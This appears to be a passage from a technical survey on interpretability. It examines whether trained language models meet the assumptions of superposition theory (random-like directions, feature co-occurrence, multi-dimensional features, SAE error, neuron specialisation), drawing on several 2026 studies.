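This test requires accurate feature directions at several layers, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers could start with small trained networks whose features they know, and make some of them wide enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. If the wide networks also had exponents above 2, such an exponent would not be a specific sign of computation in superposition.

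## Checking whether a trained network meets the theories' assumptions

The limits and guarantees described so far hold only if the features and their directions meet certain assumptions. An engineer can design a system to meet them, but an analyst has to check whether a trained network does, often using only estimates of the directions.

### Random-like directions

Most estimates of typical interference assume random feature directions. Borobia and colleagues test this assumption using leverage. A feature's leverage is the output of its pseudoinverse probe when only that feature is active, with value 1. In the earlier codebook of three axes and a fourth direction, (1, 1, 1)/√3, the leverage is 5/6 for each axis feature and 1/2 for the fourth. The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions, here 3. A feature has low leverage when other features' directions overlap heavily with its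 own.

If we rescale a probe so that it reads its own feature correctly, its squared responses to the other features add up to 1/h − 1, where h is the feature's leverage. No other linear readout that reads the feature correctly has a smaller sum. The sum is 0.2 for each axis feature and 1 for the fourth, for a total of 1.6. The Welch bound gives a minimum total of 1.33 for four features in three dimensions, which a codebook reaches only if all its features have equal leverage. This codebook's interference is therefore 1.2 times the minimum.

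Borobia and colleagues calculated the same ratio for 40 released matrices, after scaling every direction to length 1. Twenty-four are the decoders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The other 16 are feedforward output matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M, in which each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the activations. The paper sometimes calls all 40 matrices autoencoders, but its abstract and experiment description support this split. The 40 ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Random codebooks of the same shapes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so every released matrix spread its directions less evenly than a random one.

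The training of the SAEs might have caused this unevenness, regardless of what the model had learned. To check, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained in the same way, one on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of that model with random weights. The ratios were only 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy, and they were higher for the trained model in all ten layers. Most of the unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model represents. But this is only one pair of sets, and latents that never activate also affect the leverage of the others, so a difference in the number of these dead latents could explain part of the gap.

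The unevenness has little effect on typical inputs. The highest ratio was 1.2, in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. That ratio means 20 percent more squared interference on average, so a layer of width 4,096 would perform like a random code of width 3,400. The last layer of the same model had a ratio of 1.018. Dictionary size hardly changed the ratio. For Pythia-160m, it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of latents per dimension rose from 5.3 to 85.3.

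For the worst case, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before a linear probe with a threshold is certain to fail for at least one feature. The released matrices reached this point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than random codebooks of the same shape. But at the number of active latents these dictionaries were designed for, almost every feature in the random codebooks fails this test too.

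The loss function made a much larger difference. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with twice as many features as neurons and calculated a limit on the number of active features for the worst feature in each network. A limit of 4.49 means that a linear probe with a threshold can detect every feature when up to four are active, but not when five are.

| Width | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth-power error | Random code |
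|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Training with squared error gave some features such short directions that other features could be mistaken for them, which fits the 50-neuron network that ignored half its features under the same loss. The interference ratio was between 18 and 33. The released dictionaries could not have shown this problem, because the researchers had scaled all the directions in them to the same length. Fourth-power error produced better codes than random ones, but the advantage shrank from 42 percent at width 50 to 18 percent at width 400. Random directions may therefore be a reasonable approximation for wide networks that spread their errors evenly.

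### Features that occur together

The estimates for typical inputs also assume that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. If they are related, overlap can help a decoder.

Suppose two features share one dimension, and each is active with value 1 on one percent of inputs. The network can give them opposite directions and decode them with a ReLU, or give them the same direction and estimate each as half the total. The table shows the share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains. In the last column, each feature is active on 90 percent of the inputs where the other is active.

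| Arrangement | Independent features | Features that usually occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, ReLU | 99% | 9% |
| Same direction, half the total | 50% | 95% |

Opposite directions work best for independent features but poorly for features that usually occur together, because the two vectors cancel on most of the inputs that matter. If the features share a direction instead, each helps to reconstruct the other, and all the remaining errors occur on the unusual inputs where only one is active, such as the earlier text about Christmas in July. Similar directions for two related features may therefore reflect an efficient arrangement rather than a lack of space.

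Correlations also affect the readings of other features. If two active features each have an overlap of 0.3 with an absent one, they give it a false reading of 0.6. If one of the overlaps is −0.3, the false reading is zero. Borobia and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated linear readout, the average squared error depends on the features' distribution only through their second moments, which are the average square of each feature's value and the average product of each pair of values. An analyst can therefore use a table of these averages to correct an estimate of linear interference. The table isn't enough for a decoder with a threshold, because its mistakes can depend on larger groups of features.

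A direct test is to decode a sample of ordinary texts, calculate the interference from the features active on each one, and repeat the calculation with random sets of features that match the real sets in size and in how common their features are. If the real sets cause more interference than the random ones, the estimates for typical inputs are too optimistic. If they cause less, the network has probably arranged its directions to suit the data.

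In Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit SAEs, directions that were active together overlapped less than those in the codebook as a whole, which is weak evidence for the second pattern. But matching pursuit tends to select such directions, because each step removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction just chosen. A decoder without this bias would provide a more convincing test.

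If the codebook is known, guarantees that cover every sparse input, such as those of compressed sensing, don't require features to occur independently. Dependence can still be a problem when estimating the codebook, because features that always occur together may be impossible to separate.

### Features with more than one direction

The common setting gives each feature one direction and one value, but some properties don't fit this. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites the finding by Engels and colleagues (2025) that language models represent the days of the week as a ring.

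A network might represent the seven days of the week as features whose directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. If Monday is active, the readings for Sunday and Tuesday are both 0.62, so three days exceed a threshold of 1/2. The coherence is 0.90, because days almost opposite each other have an inner product of −0.90, so the coherence rule doesn't guarantee correct decoding even with one active feature. Yet decoding is easy if only one day appears at a time, since the analyst can choose the nearest point or raise the threshold to 0.8.

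Adding two days together causes a bigger problem, because Monday plus Wednesday gives a vector of length 1.25 that points exactly towards Tuesday. No decoder could use this plane alone to distinguish a text that mentions Monday and Wednesday from one that puts extra emphasis on Tuesday. A language model can avoid the problem by storing the two days at different positions in the text.

A quantity with many values, such as the length of a line of text, could form a curve in the same way. A dictionary would then cover the curve with many latents, each responding to a short stretch, and the number of latents would depend on the size of the dictionary rather than on how many properties the network represents. To test for this, the analyst can average the activations for each value of the property and check how many dimensions the averages span. If the averages for the seven days of the week span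 two dimensions and lie in calendar order, it makes more sense to count the days as one two-dimensional feature than as seven features. Compressed sensing has methods for such features that select whole groups of directions together, but the analyst has to know the groups.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued in 2024 that whether features behave linearly matters much more than whether they have one dimension. Most interpretability methods would need little change to handle features with several dimensions. But researchers would have to start again if features did not add together, or if strengthening a feature did not simply lengthen its vector.

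Hewitt tested these linear properties by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. If a direction always stood for one concept, changing the vector's length should only have changed the strength of the effect. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one.

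These vectors came from a search for unusual behaviour, so they don't show how models store features in ordinary text. Even if the activations were perfect sums of features, later layers that respond only to readings above a threshold could produce some of the same behaviour. A short vector might push only one feature over its threshold, while a longer one might push several over, with the strongest determining the behaviour. Hewitt's results still show that a successful edit at one strength is weak evidence about what a direction means. An analyst should repeat the edit at several strengths and in combination with other features.

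### Active features and unexplained error

Sparse decoders need the number of active features, k, to be small. Training an SAE doesn't show that k is small, because the designer chooses how sparse the SAE is. A TopK SAE set to 50 will have at most 50 active latents even if the network has 500 active features. The analyst has to raise the SAE's limit and measure how much the reconstruction improves, and whether the model predicts text better when the reconstruction replaces its original activations.

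Some features may also be dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens. If 50 features are each active half the time, they add 25 to k on a typical input. A histogram of how often each latent activates would reveal them. The analyst can keep them from ruining the decoding of the other features by removing the part of every activation that lies in the span of the dense directions. With 50 dense directions in a layer of width 4,096, this leaves 4,046 dimensions for the sparse features. But the analyst must estimate the dense directions accurately, because any error would affect nearly every input.

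Even good dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. The fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison explained 85 percent of the variance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum posts, estimates how much such errors harm a model by replacing its activations with an SAE's reconstruction. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Newer SAEs may do better, but the comparison shows that a small rise in loss can mean a large decline in ability.

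How much the unexplained part of an activation undermines the theory depends on what it contains. Suppose 20 features of strength 1 are active in a layer of width 4,096, and they explain 85 percent of the activation's squared length. If the rest is random noise, it adds a typical error of 0.03 to each reading. Interference between features already contributes 0.07, so the noise adds little to the total error.

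The same 15 percent could instead come from about 350 further features, each with strength 0.1. Then about 370 features would be active rather than 20, which is roughly the most that basis pursuit can recover with a codebook of a million random directions. The reconstruction error is the same size in both cases, so the analyst can't use the variance explained to distinguish them.

One test is to replace the SAE's error with random noise of the same length and run the rest of the model. If the real error harms the model's predictions more than the noise does, the part the SAE missed probably contains information that later layers use. This would show that the dictionary is incomplete, but not whether the missing information consists of sparse features, dense ones or something else.

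### What individual neurons do

The constructions for computing in superposition also assume that every feature is spread over several neurons and that each neuron serves many unrelated features. In the small network trained on fourth-power error, every neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the neurons of large language models are much more specialised.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* separates each neuron's activations into a positive and a negative pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it, and on what counts as one job.

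Cammarata argues that much apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend one job to related cases as they learn. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets examples from InceptionV1, the image model that had helped persuade researchers that superposition existed. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

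The same summary includes two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because an analyst could describe most neurons correctly and still not know how millions of them work together.

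A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Another model using these descriptions was 95 percent accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. But they also found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

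The sparsity result depends on the model and on how the neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent, or to 12 percent with a better way of ranking them.

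In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not hold for the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's activations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in response to questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels, for the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated functions if one looks only at what activates it. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases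 sampled.

This measure is especially relevant to codes because a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. If the neuron carried parts of ten unrelated codewords, that vector should contain parts of ten unrelated directions. But Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the J-lens, which could miss concepts that have no obvious token, and whose token directions failed the error-correction test described earlier. They also checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, so their evidence does not depend only on the J-lens.

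They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after an analyst changes many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. The model therefore stores the fact redundantly, as an error-correcting code would, but the neurons involved are not a random selection. Related facts should then share many neurons, whereas codewords in a good code overlap as little as possible.

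Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced which units cause a model's outputs and found that feedforward neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents do. Analysts would not choose neurons for this tracing if each one carried a random mixture of features.

These findings count against dense random codes among the neurons, but not against overlapping directions in the activations between layers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks that are using most of their capacity to have something like superposition in the activations between layers, where there is more need for compression, but argues that using it in the neurons as well would create too much interference.

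The feedforward matrices from LFM2.5-350M illustrate the difference. Each has 4.5 times as many neurons as the activations have dimensions, so the vectors the neurons add must overlap even if every neuron has only one function. If several neurons are active, interference between layers is therefore unavoidable. But if neurons are the right units, the analyst already knows this part of the codebook exactly, because it consists of the output weights.

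Specialised neurons would also limit how many functions a layer computes. A typical feedforward block of width 4,096 has 16,384 neurons, or about 33,000 poles. If each pole computes one function, the block computes far fewer than the limit of about 12 million from the earlier parameter count. Its weights would go towards making a modest number of functions accurate or flexible rather than fitting in as many as possible.

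These neurons are also not sparse enough for a decoder to recover all their values from the layer's output. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of width 5,376, so 286,000 neurons per token means about 4,600 per layer. If the neurons' vectors pointed in random directions, basis pursuit could recover the values only if there were no more than about 1,400 such neurons per layer, according to Donoho and colleagues' formula. Later layers probably respond to combinations of these neurons, or to the strongest ones, instead of recovering each value separately.

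### Errors that cost different amounts

An error-correcting code usually protects every message equally, because its designer doesn't know which one the sender will choose. Engineers can protect some parts of a message more than others, but they have to decide in advance which parts matter. Training a network involves no such decision, and it reduces an error only to the extent that the error raises the loss on the training data.

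Suppose one feature is active on one token in ten and another on one token in a million. If a mistake about either adds the same amount to the loss each time, mistakes about the common feature add 100,000 times as much overall. A network can reduce its loss by giving the common feature a direction nearly orthogonal to the others and letting thousands of rare features overlap. The codebook would then have high coherence and a poor worst-case guarantee, even though this would be an efficient use of the network's dimensions.

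*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to connections between features. When an earlier feature writes to the activations and a later one reads from them, the overlap between their directions acts as a connection, called a virtual weight. Some virtual weights are useful, but others exist only because too many features share the space. These count as interference if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

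Researchers can't tell which kind a virtual weight is from its size. Turner and colleagues therefore score each one by how much it changes the model's outputs and by whether that change helps or harms its predictions. They use this approach on a one-layer language model. In an earlier toy model, the effect on the loss predicted which weights belonged to the circuit the network was trained to implement.

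In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights had no effect over millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. The model may have learned to keep those features apart, or the features may just be rare. If two independent features are each active on one token in 100,000, they will be active together about once in ten billion tokens. In either case, their overlap does almost no harm on ordinary text, but someone who deliberately activated both could still cause an error.

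### Assumptions, tests and consequences

| Assumption | Test | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The directions are as evenly spread as random ones | Compare their leverages with those of a random codebook of the same shape | Capacity estimates for random codebooks are too high, though only slightly for the released dictionaries |
| The directions are unrelated to which features occur together | Compare interference on real texts with interference from random sets of features | Error rates for typical inputs are wrong, while guarantees for every sparse input still hold |
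| Each feature has one direction | Average the activations for each value of a property and count the dimensions that the averages span | Coherence rules and feature counts become misleading, and the decoder has to select groups of directions |
| Features add together and scale with strength | Apply edits at several strengths and in combination | The equation h = Wf no longer describes the activations, so none of the decoder guarantees apply |
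| Few features are active | Raise k and measure how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Sparse decoders fail, even with the right codebook |
| The unexplained part is only noise | Replace it with random noise of the same length and compare the model's predictions | The codebook is incomplete, and k may be far higher than it appears |
| Each neuron serves many unrelated features | Check what the neuron adds to the activations in different contexts | Constructions with heavily shared neurons do not describe the layer, although directions between layers may still overlap |
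| All errors matter equally | Remove individual overlaps and measure the change in loss | Minimum distance and coherence do not predict which errors the network avoids |
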